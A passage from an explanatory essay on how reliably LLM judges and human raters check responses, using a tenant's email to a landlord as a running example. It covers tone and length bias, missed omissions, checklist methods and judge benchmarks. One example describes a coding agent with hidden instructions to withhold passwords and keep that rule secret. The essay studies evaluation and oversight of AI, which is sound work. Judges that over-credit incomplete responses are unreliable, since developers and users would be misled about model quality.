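| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalised an irritating tone far more than a serious factual error. This is strong evidence that tone affects this judge's verdicts even when the content stays the same. But the change in tone was extreme. B is curt but doesn't mock the landlord, so the judge would presumably penalise it much less. The judge may also have missed many of the factual errors, in which case 13% understates its penalty for errors it detects.

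Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness alongside their overall preference. Across the models under test, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.963 with completeness, even though nobody checked the responses against a list of requirements. A judge that likes a response may give it high marks for everything, so the style correlation is weaker evidence of style's influence than it appears.

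None of these experiments varies politeness alone while keeping the omission the same. A researcher could do this with the landlord request by writing friendly and blunt emails, each with and without the visit times, and having the judge compare both incomplete emails with the same complete one. Asking the judge separately whether each email offers the times would show whether the friendly tone kept it from detecting the omission or made up for it. Repeating this with several hundred requests would give a direct estimate of tone's effect.

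### Human raters and assertive writing

Reward models often learn from human choices, so they may favour good presentation partly because people do. Zhang and colleagues found that in data from Arena, 7.6% of the responses users preferred contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of those they rejected. The gap was much larger in GPT-4's AlpacaEval verdicts, at 42.8% and 16.8%. These are correlations, and they may arise because better models use more formatting.

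*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, since the instructions could have changed the real number of errors.

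The crowdworkers missed some factual errors and some places where a response misrepresented the request, and they missed more of these in assertive responses than in cautious ones. This is evidence that style can hide a failure as well as compensate for it. The crowdworkers also rated assertive responses higher for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68, although good responses may seem more assertive because they are good.

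Assertiveness had no significant effect on how often the crowdworkers reported irrelevant content or broken format and length requirements, so an assertive tone might not hide C's extra words. The experiment doesn't show whether a confident or friendly tone would hide A's missing times, because none of Hosking and colleagues' ten error categories was for leaving out part of the request.

Another result from the same study suggests that it could. The researchers sometimes showed raters a response to a completely different request. Raters correctly scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors in it, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of the response seems to have affected their judgment of its facts. If a good opinion works the same way, a rater who likes A's tone may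 be too quick to assume that A contains everything the tenant asked for.

People can do better when the task is narrower. Zeng and colleagues report 94% agreement between experts on LLMBar, compared with 66% and 63% in two earlier collections of general preferences. Much of the difference comes from choosing pairs with a clear answer, but the experts also had to consider only whether the response followed the instruction.

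### When a preference for length penalises omissions

A bias towards longer responses can penalize omissions, because leaving something out usually makes a response shorter. If the tenant's chatbot rewrote A to include a sentence about Thursday and Saturday, the complete email would be about 11 words longer. A judge that simply preferred longer responses would choose it for its length rather than its completeness.

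Between A and B, however, a preference for length favours A, the incomplete response. A's greeting, sympathy and thanks add 37 words, more than three times the length of B's sentence about the visit times. If a judge gave c points for every word, A would lose 11c points by omitting that sentence but gain 37c from the pleasantries. A preference for length therefore works against the incomplete response when the two have a similar style, but can favour it when it contains more padding.

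The 63% drop for shortened responses in the experiment by Feuer and colleagues suggests that the preference for longer responses can be strong. The model that shortened them had instructions to keep the facts, but it may have cut useful explanations, so some of the penalty could be deserved. In data from Zhang and colleagues, the AlpacaEval responses that GPT-4 preferred averaged 325 words, and those it rejected averaged 239. The gap was smaller for Arena users, whose preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. The longer responses may also have covered more of the request.

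Correcting for length can help incomplete responses. A later version of AlpacaEval estimates what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. This should reduce the advantage A gets from its pleasantries. But if the judge overlooks missing parts, an incomplete response may lose points only for being shorter, and the correction reduces that penalty too.

A response can also fail by being too long. Email C exceeds the tenant's word limit by 40 words, and a judge that favours longer emails would score it higher for that extra length.

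## Why a missing part is harder to notice than a wrong one

A judge that prefers the friendly email A to the complete email B may not have noticed that A lacks the visit times. This should happen often, because an omission leaves no passage in the response for the judge to react to. To notice it, the judge has to list what the tenant asked for and look for each item in the email, but it can give an overall verdict without doing that. So judges should miss omissions more often than errors in the text.

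Compare A with an email that says the boiler has been broken since Tuesday. The word "Tuesday" can remind the judge that the tenant said Monday. If it doesn't, the judge may still find the mistake by going through the requirements one by one. With A, only that search can help. Let v be the chance that the judge notices a visible error just by reading, and let s be the chance that it searches for the requirement and gets the right answer. If the two are independent,

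P(notices the missing times) = s

P(notices the wrong day) = v + (1 − v) × s

The difference is v × (1 − s). With v at 50% and s at 40%, the judge notices the wrong day in 70% of cases and the missing times in 40%. If s rises to 95%, the figures become 97.5% and 95%, and the gap almost disappears. The argument therefore holds even if judges are good at recognising an omission when they look for one, as long as they often don't look.

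### Objections to the argument

A response that is too long can also fail without containing a faulty passage. Email C runs to 160 words, but each of its sentences is fine, and the tenant could fix it by cutting almost any 40 words. Its length should therefore be easy to miss too, and the judge has to count words as well as remember the limit. Some omissions are easy to notice, though, as when an email says "I can let you in at the times below" and then stops. Email A has no such hint that something is missing. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), in which experts classified mistakes in answers about scholarly papers, reports that subtle omissions could do as much harm as major ones because the answer seemed informative enough.

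The judge also sees the landlord request, which names both visit times. A language model can draw on every word of the request while it processes the email, so the search may take no special effort. This objection is strong for four short requirements but weaker for long instructions. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that a checklist helped judges much more when requirements came from a system prompt or an earlier turn than when they were all in a single request.

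A judge asked for an overall verdict can still look for missing parts. It can list the request's requirements before it decides, and a model that reasons before answering may do so without a special prompt. Experiments can test whether judges actually do this and whether it is enough.

### When a second email exposes the gap

In a pairwise comparison, the other response can help a judge notice an omission. A judge that reads A and B together finds Thursday evening and Saturday morning in B, and can then check whether A offers them too. Comparing A with C would expose the same gap, since C also includes the times. The judge still has to take into account that the tenant asked for the times, or it may treat them as an optional detail.

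Comparison helps less with C's length. C looks long next to B, which has about 30 words, but the judge has to go back to the request to find the 120-word limit.

If the judge compares A with its blunt version, the comparison won't reveal the missing visit time, because neither email includes one. The judge is right to prefer the friendly email, since both meet the same requirements. But a preference dataset would list an email without a visit time as the chosen response, and a judge that scores each email separately could give both a high score. Pairs that share an omission may be common when one model writes all the candidates. In Vasileva's experiment with retries, models tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

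### Finding lines deleted from a document

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models can find something missing. Models receive an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and must list exactly the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks use poems, number sequences, and code changes from GitHub. A simple program could solve all of them by comparing the two texts.

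The table shows F1 scores for some of the 14 models. A model loses points both for overlooking a missing line and for listing one that isn't missing.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
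| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 38.7% | 29.5% | 23.1% | 30.4% |

Fu and colleagues then ran three models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick) on two variations of the task. In one, they added lines that did not belong in the text instead of deleting lines from it. In the other, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted one.

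| Task | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|
| Find inserted lines | about 99.5% | at least 86.2% |
| Find deleted lines | 30.2% to 73.5% | 29.0% to 35.7% |
| Find deleted lines, with a marker in each gap | 50.4% to 87.4% | 46.8% to 64.9% |

The models found inserted lines far more easily than deleted ones. However, the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset. Such lines stand out in a poem and even more in code, so a model could find them without comparing the two documents. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much harder omissions are to find. Lines by the same poet would have made a fairer test.

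The marker tests an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the design behind most language models) use other parts of its input. For each word, the model computes how well that word matches the "keys" of other words and takes most of its information from the best matches. A deleted line has no key in the edited copy, so the model cannot attend to it. Fu and colleagues reasoned that a marker would provide a key, and scores rose for all three models when the marker was added.

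But a marker also shows the model where each gap is and how many there are, which would make the task easier whatever caused the difficulty. The deleted line still has keys in the original document, so a model could start there and look for a match in the copy. Similarly, a judge could start from "Thursday evening" in the tenant's request and find no match in A. Fu and colleagues call their explanation an initial hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't support anything stronger.

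Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, which seems worrying for a judge that has to find a single missing part. F1 may explain some of the drop, because one wrongly listed line lowers precision much more when two lines are missing than when fifty are. Reasoning improved the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 7.9% on average and used about 8,000 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. The models may have been trying to write out the whole document again.

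Judging the landlord email is easier than AbsenceBench in one respect, because the judge checks four requirements rather than a poem of 100 to 1,000 lines. It is harder in two others. The AbsenceBench prompt tells the model to look for missing lines, which an ordinary judging prompt doesn't do. The model can also look for exact copies, whereas a judge has to recognise that "I'm in after six on Thursday" offers an evening visit. The scores therefore can't predict how often a judge would miss A's gap. But they weaken the objection that having the request in view is enough to notice an omission, since these models had the complete text and still overlooked many of the deletions.

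### Omissions and added errors in clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to ordinary judging. The judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and the clinical note written from it, then looks for problems in the note. Many doctors now have an AI system draft these notes from a recording. Fox and colleagues built pairs of notes that differ in one fault. In 293 pairs, the faulty note leaves out a fact that the other note states. In 202 pairs, it contains a statement that the researchers added or altered.

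The judge scores each note without seeing the other, and then

paired score = share of pairs in which the faulty note scores lower + half the share of ties

Fox and colleagues tried eight simple judge prompts. Four asked only whether the transcript supported the note, so they unsurprisingly did badly on omissions. The other four are a better test because they also asked whether anything important was missing. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, these four scored 0.792 to 0.939 on added or altered content but only 0.539 to 0.634 on omissions.

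Part of this gap may exist because the note still states the missing fact elsewhere in 57 of the 293 omission pairs, and a judge could reasonably ignore such an omission. But even when the fact was completely gone, the best of the four prompts scored 0.690, well below its 0.939 on added or altered content. The gap also appeared when Fox and colleagues ran two of the eight prompts on a Google Gemini judge, which scored 0.951 and 0.961 on added or altered content and 0.551 and 0.683 on omissions.

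Telling the judge to look for omissions helped a little. Fox and colleagues run this kind of judge in production, and its prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that line didn't improve detection. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of incomplete notes the judge flagged from 16.4% to 25.6%. The judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes.

The results changed much more when the judge had to go through a list of facts. The table compares several methods on the same notes.

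| What the judge does | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one yes/no verdict | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Gives a score, combined over eight attempts | 0.939 | 0.634 |
| Lists the facts and checks them while reasoning, then gives one score | 0.978 | 0.670 |
| Answers a checklist of about 25 items | 0.744 | 0.647 |
| Checks about 62 facts from the transcript, one verdict each | 0.665 | 0.817 |
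| Checks a shorter, audited list of facts, one verdict each | 0.661 | 0.795 |

The gap is reversed for the last two methods. A judge that counts how many of the listed facts appear in the note is good at finding omissions, but a false addition doesn't lower the count. This strongly supports the argument because it shows that the kind of fault a judge misses depends on what it has to look for. A tenant's checklist would likewise catch the missing visit times but not an invented sentence about a gas leak.

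Giving the judge a list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a subset of 151 pairs, a judge that gave one overall score reached 0.570 on omissions. This rose to 0.634 with the list in its prompt, 0.670 when it could reason first, and 0.699 with both. Separate verdicts on each fact reached 0.786. The figures with the list in the prompt come from single runs, so the differences among them are uncertain. Still, even with the list and room to reason, a judge giving an overall score did worse on omissions than one giving separate verdicts.

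Averaging can hide an omission even after the judge has found it. When Fox and colleagues averaged the verdicts on about 38 facts per note, complete notes scored 0.953 and incomplete ones 0.929, because a single missing fact hardly changes the average. A rule that flagged a note if any critical fact was missing worked better. With both methods set to flag 2.1% of complete notes, the rule caught 20.6% of the incomplete ones and the average caught 7.6%. Both rates are low, so separate checks are still far from reliable. Lee and colleagues also found that judges still miss failures when given a ready-made checklist.

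These results apply only partly to the landlord email. A consultation can contain dozens of facts, and a good note leaves some of them out, so the judge has to decide what belongs in it, whereas the tenant specified exactly what belongs in the email. Fox and colleagues also ran most of their judges without reasoning and with a tight limit on answer length, to match what they consider typical in practice. Their findings are more relevant to a judge that checks a response against a long system prompt or conversation, because that judge also has to work out which instructions matter.

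### Missing entries in an answer key

Listing the items that fit a rule can be harder for a model than judging them one at a time. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged each word separately or listed all the words that fit. Across Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, F1 rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. All the words were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall any.

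Chen and colleagues also planted errors in answer keys (lists of answers a grader should accept) and had models review them. The models detected a wrong entry six to seven times as often as a missing one. To notice a missing entry, a reviewer has to think of the answer, rather than just question what is on the list. Some of the detections were false alarms. In a comparison that subtracts models' complaints about correct keys, detection was 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for missing ones, and the 0.09 was not clearly above zero.

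The landlord request makes the requirements easier to list, since the judge can copy them from the request instead of thinking of them. Reasoning can also remove the difficulty when there is a clear rule to apply. On the word lists, GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing fell from 0.259 to 0.008 when it reasoned first. A judge that can reason first should therefore be able to list the requirements of a short request. The difficulty is more likely to remain when a request leaves requirements unstated, such as the expectation that an email will be in a language the landlord reads.

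### Evidence about people

Human labelers provide many of the preferences that reward models learn from, so it also matters whether people overlook what is missing. Psychologists have studied related biases for decades, but their findings apply to labelers rather than models, which may miss omissions for different reasons.

The feature-positive effect first appeared in experiments with pigeons. The birds saw two displays that were identical except for one feature, such as a black dot, and got food for pecking at only one of them. Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, reports that pigeons learned to tell the displays apart when the feature was on the display that earned food. They did not learn when food depended on the feature's absence, even though the two tasks contain the same information. Human adults show a milder version of the effect.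 McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986), in *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, used cards with letters, where the feature was a pair of matching letters. In their first experiment, people solved the task in significantly fewer trials when a match was the signal than when the absence of a match was.

In a later experiment with pigeons, the effect appeared when the feature covered 0.5% of the display but reversed when it covered 7%. These tasks also differ from labeling, because the animal or person has to learn from feedback what matters, while a labeler can read it in the request. Visual search is closer to checking an email. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it, but they take longer to find a plain circle among circles with lines as more of those are added. In the second case, they seem to have to check the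 circles one by one, much as a labeler must go through an email to confirm that it contains no visit time.

Consumer researchers use the term omission neglect for people's tendency to overlook missing information and judge confidently from what they have. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, by Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, reports three experiments on why shoppers' judgments often depend little on how many of a product's attributes they know, and why opinions based on a few attributes are more extreme and confident than they should be. The comparison with labelers is imperfect here too, because a shopper reading a camera advert may have no list of what it should mention, while a labeler reading A has the tenant's request.

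Several things reduce omission neglect. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information, and made more moderate judgments, when they thought in concrete rather than abstract terms. According to *Benefits of deciding now and not later*, learning about a product before choosing may also help. In other experiments, a good mood made people want more information before an important purchase. Similarly, writing down the tenant's four requirements before reading any email seems likely to help labelers, but none of these experiments tested that.

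The human evidence closest to judging responses doesn't show that omissions are harder to notice than errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, some with planted faults. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the PcMED Project's summary of the research, reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians did not have the source document alongside the drafts, so a wrong statement may have looked as plausible as a right one. If so, v in the formula above would be close to zero, and errors would be no easier to notice than omissions.

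## How well judges check requirements one at a time

In a per-requirement check, the judge has to answer a question such as "Does the email offer Thursday evening or Saturday morning?", so it has to look for those times. It can still answer wrongly, and it won't report an omission if the checklist has no question about it.

### From a checklist to a score

The check involves writing a checklist, judging each item and then combining the verdicts. The judge can receive the items one at a time or all together.

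A single wrong verdict can change the ranking. Response D mentions the broken boiler but not Monday. If the judge still marks that requirement as met, D scores 4 out of 4 and ties with B. Judges can also be too strict. B says "Tell me the date it will be repaired", and a judge might treat this as a demand rather than a request because of its tone, and mark the repair date as unmet. B would then score 3 out of 4, the same as A.

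Under the all-or-nothing rule, overly strict verdicts do more damage as the checklist grows, because a single one is enough to fail a complete response. Let t be the chance that the judge recognises a met requirement, and let o be the chance that it over-credits an unmet one. If its mistakes are independent, then for k requirements

P(a complete response passes) = t^k

P(a response that fails one requirement passes) = t^(k − 1) × o

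If a judge passes 95% of met requirements (t) and 30% of omitted ones (o), it passes 81% of complete responses to a four-part request and 26% of those missing one part. With ten parts, it passes 60% and 19%, so it wrongly fails two in five complete responses.

### Partly met requirements

*MCJudgeBench*, which Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, measures such mistakes. It has 141 instructions with 653 requirements, taken from ComplexBench and InFoBench. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote one response to each instruction, because stronger models would have left too few failures to test. People then labelled each requirement, giving 555 a yes, 65 a no and 33 a partial. Three annotators who labelled the same tenth of the instructions agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.)

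The judge receives the instruction, the response and the whole checklist in one call. The prompt includes instructions to judge each requirement independently, not to assume missing information, and not to reward fluency or overall quality when the response violates a requirement. These are sensible precautions against scoring a response higher for its tone.

The judges still gave too much credit. Lee and colleagues publish a confusion matrix for every judge, which shows how often it chose each verdict for each correct label. Most judges marked partly met requirements as "yes" more often than as "partial". The judges they examined label by label did best on "yes", worse on "no" and by far the worst on "partial".

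D's first requirement is a typical partial case. A judge that searches for the boiler problem finds "broken" and may not check the day. A's missing times would get a "no", which judges recognise more reliably. A per-requirement check should therefore be better at catching A's gap than D's. However, there are only 33 partial labels, so each one changes the result by three percentage points, and Lee and colleagues concede that "partial" can be hard to distinguish from the other two labels.

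### A judge that always says yes

The usual measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its labels that are correct. On this benchmark, a judge that marked every requirement as met without reading anything would have an accuracy of

555/653 = 0.850

Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for yes, no and partial, with equal weight for each label. The judge that always says yes has a precision of 0.850 and a recall of 1 on the yes label, so its F1 there is 0.919. On the other two labels it is zero, because the judge never uses them. Then

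macro-F1 = (0.919 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.306

The table compares this imaginary judge with most of the real ones. The last column shows the share of requirements whose labels varied across five repeated runs.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Label changed in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 0.858 | 0.598 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.4% |
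| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 0.853 | 0.529 | 24.2% |
| Always yes | 0.850 | 0.306 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.770 | 0.441 | 35.4% |

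Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, four of them both with and without reasoning. Only three of the 11 resulting accuracy scores were above 0.850, and the best corresponds to about 560 correct labels, five more than a judge that always says yes would get. All seven judges had a much higher macro-F1 than the always-yes judge. Choosing by accuracy alone would favor the always-yes judge over Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best macro-F1.

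Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 also under-credited some requirements. A judge that only over-credited could get at most 98 labels wrong, because only 98 requirements were not fully met, and it would score at least 0.850. GPT-5.2 got about 147 wrong, so at least 49 of its mistakes were met requirements that it marked as partial or unmet.

The same base rate affects how much a developer can trust a verdict of "unmet". Suppose a judge catches 70% of unmet requirements and wrongly marks 5% of met ones as unmet. If a model meets 85 of 100 requirements, the judge reports about 10.5 real failures and 4.25 false ones, so 71% of its "unmet" verdicts are right. If a better model meets 95 of 100, the same judge has fewer real failures to find. It reports about 3.5 real failures and 4.75 false ones, so most of its "unmet" verdicts are wrong.

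### Verdicts that change

The five runs in the table used the same prompt and a temperature of 1, which lets a model's output vary. The share of unstable labels ranged from 2.9% to 35.4%. Lee and colleagues then turned this variation off and changed the prompt's layout, for instance by reordering the requirements. This changed 2.9% to 10.5% of the labels. Rewording the response without affecting compliance changed 3.6% to 7.5%.

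Most of this variation looks like noise, because when a new layout changed whether a label was correct, it fixed a wrong label about as often as it made a right one wrong. Stable labels can also be inaccurate, since the judge that always answers yes gives the same labels in every layout.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it, but it made three of them less stable over repeated runs. Claude Haiku 4.5's share of unstable labels rose from 2.9% to 14.1%. The judge may label a borderline requirement differently each time it reasons about it.

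### Requirements that judges dispute

Most requirements are easy to check. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the harder ones. It starts with 20,685 requirements from six instruction-following benchmarks, with responses from nine open models, and keeps only the 3,486 on which judges disagreed. Each is labelled yes or no, with no option for a requirement that is partly met.

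The benchmark, published in March 2026, reports balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of met requirements judged met + share of unmet requirements judged unmet)/2

A judge that always says yes gets 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

The labels come mostly from models. Four judges (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and an experimental version of DeepSeek V3.2) first checked each response against its whole checklist. Pan and colleagues discarded every requirement on which all four agreed. The four judges then checked each remaining requirement on its own. The 2,034 requirements on which they now agreed form the easy set. For the others, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' arguments, and each judged the requirement. The 1,452 requirements on which these two agreed form the hard set, and Pan and colleagues dropped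 the rest.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy on the hard set | Part in setting the hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.81% | final reviewer |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.04% | none |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.93% | none |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.89% | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.55% | final reviewer |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.28% | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.08% | one of the first four judges |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.17% | earlier version was one of the first four |
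| GPT-4o | 55.97% | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.65% | one of the first four judges |

GPT-4o's result is the most worrying, because many instruction-following benchmarks have used the model as their judge. It scored 84.41% on the easy set but only slightly better than guessing on the hard one.

The procedure affects several of the other scores. o3 had an advantage because it helped set the labels, so Gemini 3 Pro's 83.04% is better evidence of what a strong judge can do. The first four judges had a disadvantage because the hard set contains only requirements on which they disagreed. At least one of the four was wrong on each requirement, so their average accuracy could not have exceeded 75% when Pan and colleagues built the set. This selection partly explains Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score.

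The first round also removed any requirement that all four judges got wrong. In a separate test against human labels, the four were right 96.6% of the time when they agreed. If they were all wrong on 3.4% of the roughly 17,000 requirements missing from the benchmark, they would share nearly 600 mistakes. The true number is probably lower, since that test used requirements on which judges had disagreed, but a developer could not find these mistakes by comparing the judges.

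The labels also contain mistakes. Two people checked 160 of them and agreed with 85.0%. A judge that matched these people perfectly would therefore score about 85%, and small differences near the top of the table mean little.

### One requirement or the whole list

A judge can answer the four questions about the landlord email in four separate calls or in a single call. Pan and colleagues compared the two methods on a sample from both sets. With either method, the judges explained their reasoning before answering.

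| Judge | Requirements | One at a time | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | all | 82.17% | 70.44% |
| GPT-4.1 | easy | 95.72% | 79.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | hard | 63.23% | 59.03% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | all | 77.38% | 69.90% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | easy | 87.99% | 77.18% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | hard | 62.80% | 57.61% |

Checking requirements one at a time probably helps GPT-4.1 less than its gain of nearly 12 points on the easy set suggests. The label of an easy requirement is the verdict that GPT-4.1 and three other judges gave when they checked it on its own, so GPT-4.1 is largely agreeing with its own earlier answer. Easy requirements are also, by definition, ones that the judges disagreed on when they saw the whole list. On the hard set, where neither problem arises in this form, single checks were only four to five points better.

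*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a judge benchmark with 2,458 human-labelled requirements, 1,615 for research reports and 843 for the work of coding agents. Putting several requirements into one call made little difference to accuracy on the research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. For the coding agents, the judge reads a record of everything the agent did, which averages 49,400 tokens. All six judges in this test lost accuracy on these records once a call contained four or five requirements, often by ten points or more.

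The accuracy a judge loses by checking several requirements in one call therefore seems to depend on how much text it has to search. The loss is probably small for a short email with four requirements.

In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, asking the judge for an explanation first added 7 to 9 points with both methods. Explanations lowered GPT-4's score on LLMBar, but there it was choosing between two whole responses. A judge that has to explain its decision about a single requirement is less able to stray to other things.

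### When the requirement is to include something

The visit times fall under what Pan and colleagues call content inclusion, where the response must contain a particular piece of information. If judges had special trouble with missing content even when asked about it directly, they should do worse on this type. The table gives ordinary accuracy for the four judges that Pan and colleagues compared by type.

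| Judge | Content inclusion | Quantity limits | Order of items | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.8% | 86.6% | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| o3-mini | 80.6% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 71.2% |

All four scored within about a point of their own average on content inclusion. This fits the explanation that judges overlook omissions mainly because they don't look for them, but the evidence is indirect because these figures combine requirements the response met with those it missed. A judge could recognise nearly all the content that was present, wrongly credit half of what was missing, and still score close to its average.

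Judges had more trouble with requirements that are vague or need strict checking, such as staying in a role, staying on topic or following a given format. For example, the requirement "write like a considerate neighbour" would be harder to judge than "offer Thursday evening".

### Different judges, different scores

A model's benchmark score depends on how strict the judge is. Pan and colleagues had GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and GPT-5.1 score the same Qwen2.5 7B responses to the requests in CFBench. When the judges checked all of a request's requirements together without explaining their verdicts, GPT-4o gave the model 80% and GPT-5.1 gave it 55%. When they checked requirements one at a time and explained each verdict, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

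The better method cut the gap between the three judges' scores from 25 points to 12. A developer who compares a model's score from one judge with a rival's score from another could still mistake a difference between judges for a difference between models. The scores may also have moved closer together without becoming more accurate, since Pan and colleagues had no human labels for these responses to check them against.

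In RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues inspected the mistakes of leading judges and found two common types. One is giving too much credit for a requirement based on fragmentary evidence. In an example adapted from a real case, a coding agent has hidden instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention this rule to the user. When a user asks for a secret key, the agent refuses but explains that a strict rule forbids it. The judge has to check whether the agent kept its instructions to itself, and wrongly marks that requirement as met because the agent refused to reveal the key, which was a separate requirement.

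The other type of error is adding conditions that aren't in the requirement, such as a particular wording. When judging coding agents, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory or applied rules when their conditions hadn't been met. The second mistake is like failing B for having no summary line when only emails over 100 words need one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. GPT-5.4 was also lenient on research reports, so a developer can't rely on a judge being equally strict in every task.

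The best judges on RuVerBench scored about as well as the human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports, and GPT-5.4 had 89.4% on coding agents. The annotators, measured against the final labels, averaged 94.5% and 90.5%. The judges' scores are much higher than those on RubricEval's hard set, partly because the judges are newer and partly because RuVerBench doesn't select disputed requirements. Peng and colleagues also removed requirements that were ambiguous, subjective or made up of several conditions, which are the kind that produce partial compliance.

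A second judge could often catch what the first one missed, because the overlap in mistakes among those three leading judges averaged only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding agents. Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority verdict helps less. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, because further votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Telling a judge to be strict does not reliably fix over-crediting. A prompt that required explicit and complete compliance raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on coding agents by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. The instruction may help a lenient judge, but it will make an already strict one start rejecting requirements that were met.

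### Violations made on purpose

Judges appear much better at finding failures in some tests. *SEQUOR* is a benchmark of 50-turn conversations in which a judge checks every response against the user's current constraints. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested four candidate judges before using the benchmark. They paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 to write one answer that satisfied each constraint and one that violated it.

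| Judge | Recognised the violation | Recognised compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 98.6% | 91.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 98.4% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 235B, no reasoning | 98.1% | 84.9% |

Here the judges were better at identifying failures than at confirming that a requirement was met, the reverse of the pattern in *MCJudgeBench* and *IF-RewardBench*. This is likely because the failures were deliberate. A model asked to violate "write entirely in capital letters" will probably write the whole answer in lower case, while a model asked to follow it is more likely to miss the capitals in one heading. The second kind of failure is much harder to see, and it is the kind judges meet in practice.

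The labels may also be less reliable for answers meant to satisfy a constraint than for answers meant to break one. A model can easily break a constraint on purpose, but it will sometimes fail to satisfy a difficult one. Canaverde and colleagues inspected only some of the answers by hand, so the judge may have been right to reject some of the answers counted as wrongly rejected.

The choice of constraints also helped the judges. To remove subjective constraints, Canaverde and colleagues kept only those on which three judges usually agreed, and all three judges were either models they tested or close variants of those models. They also left out constraints on content, so none of the violations resembled A's missing visit times. A developer can therefore infer very little from the 98% detection rate about how often a judge would notice that omission.

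### When the checklist leaves something out

So far, the checklist has been correct. Suppose instead that a model drafts it from the landlord request and leaves out the visit times. Even if the judge answers every question correctly, A then scores 3 out of 3, the same as B, while C and D score 2 out of 3.

If the checklist includes a requirement with probability c, and the judge recognises that the requirement is unmet with probability d, then

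P(the check finds the omission) = c × d

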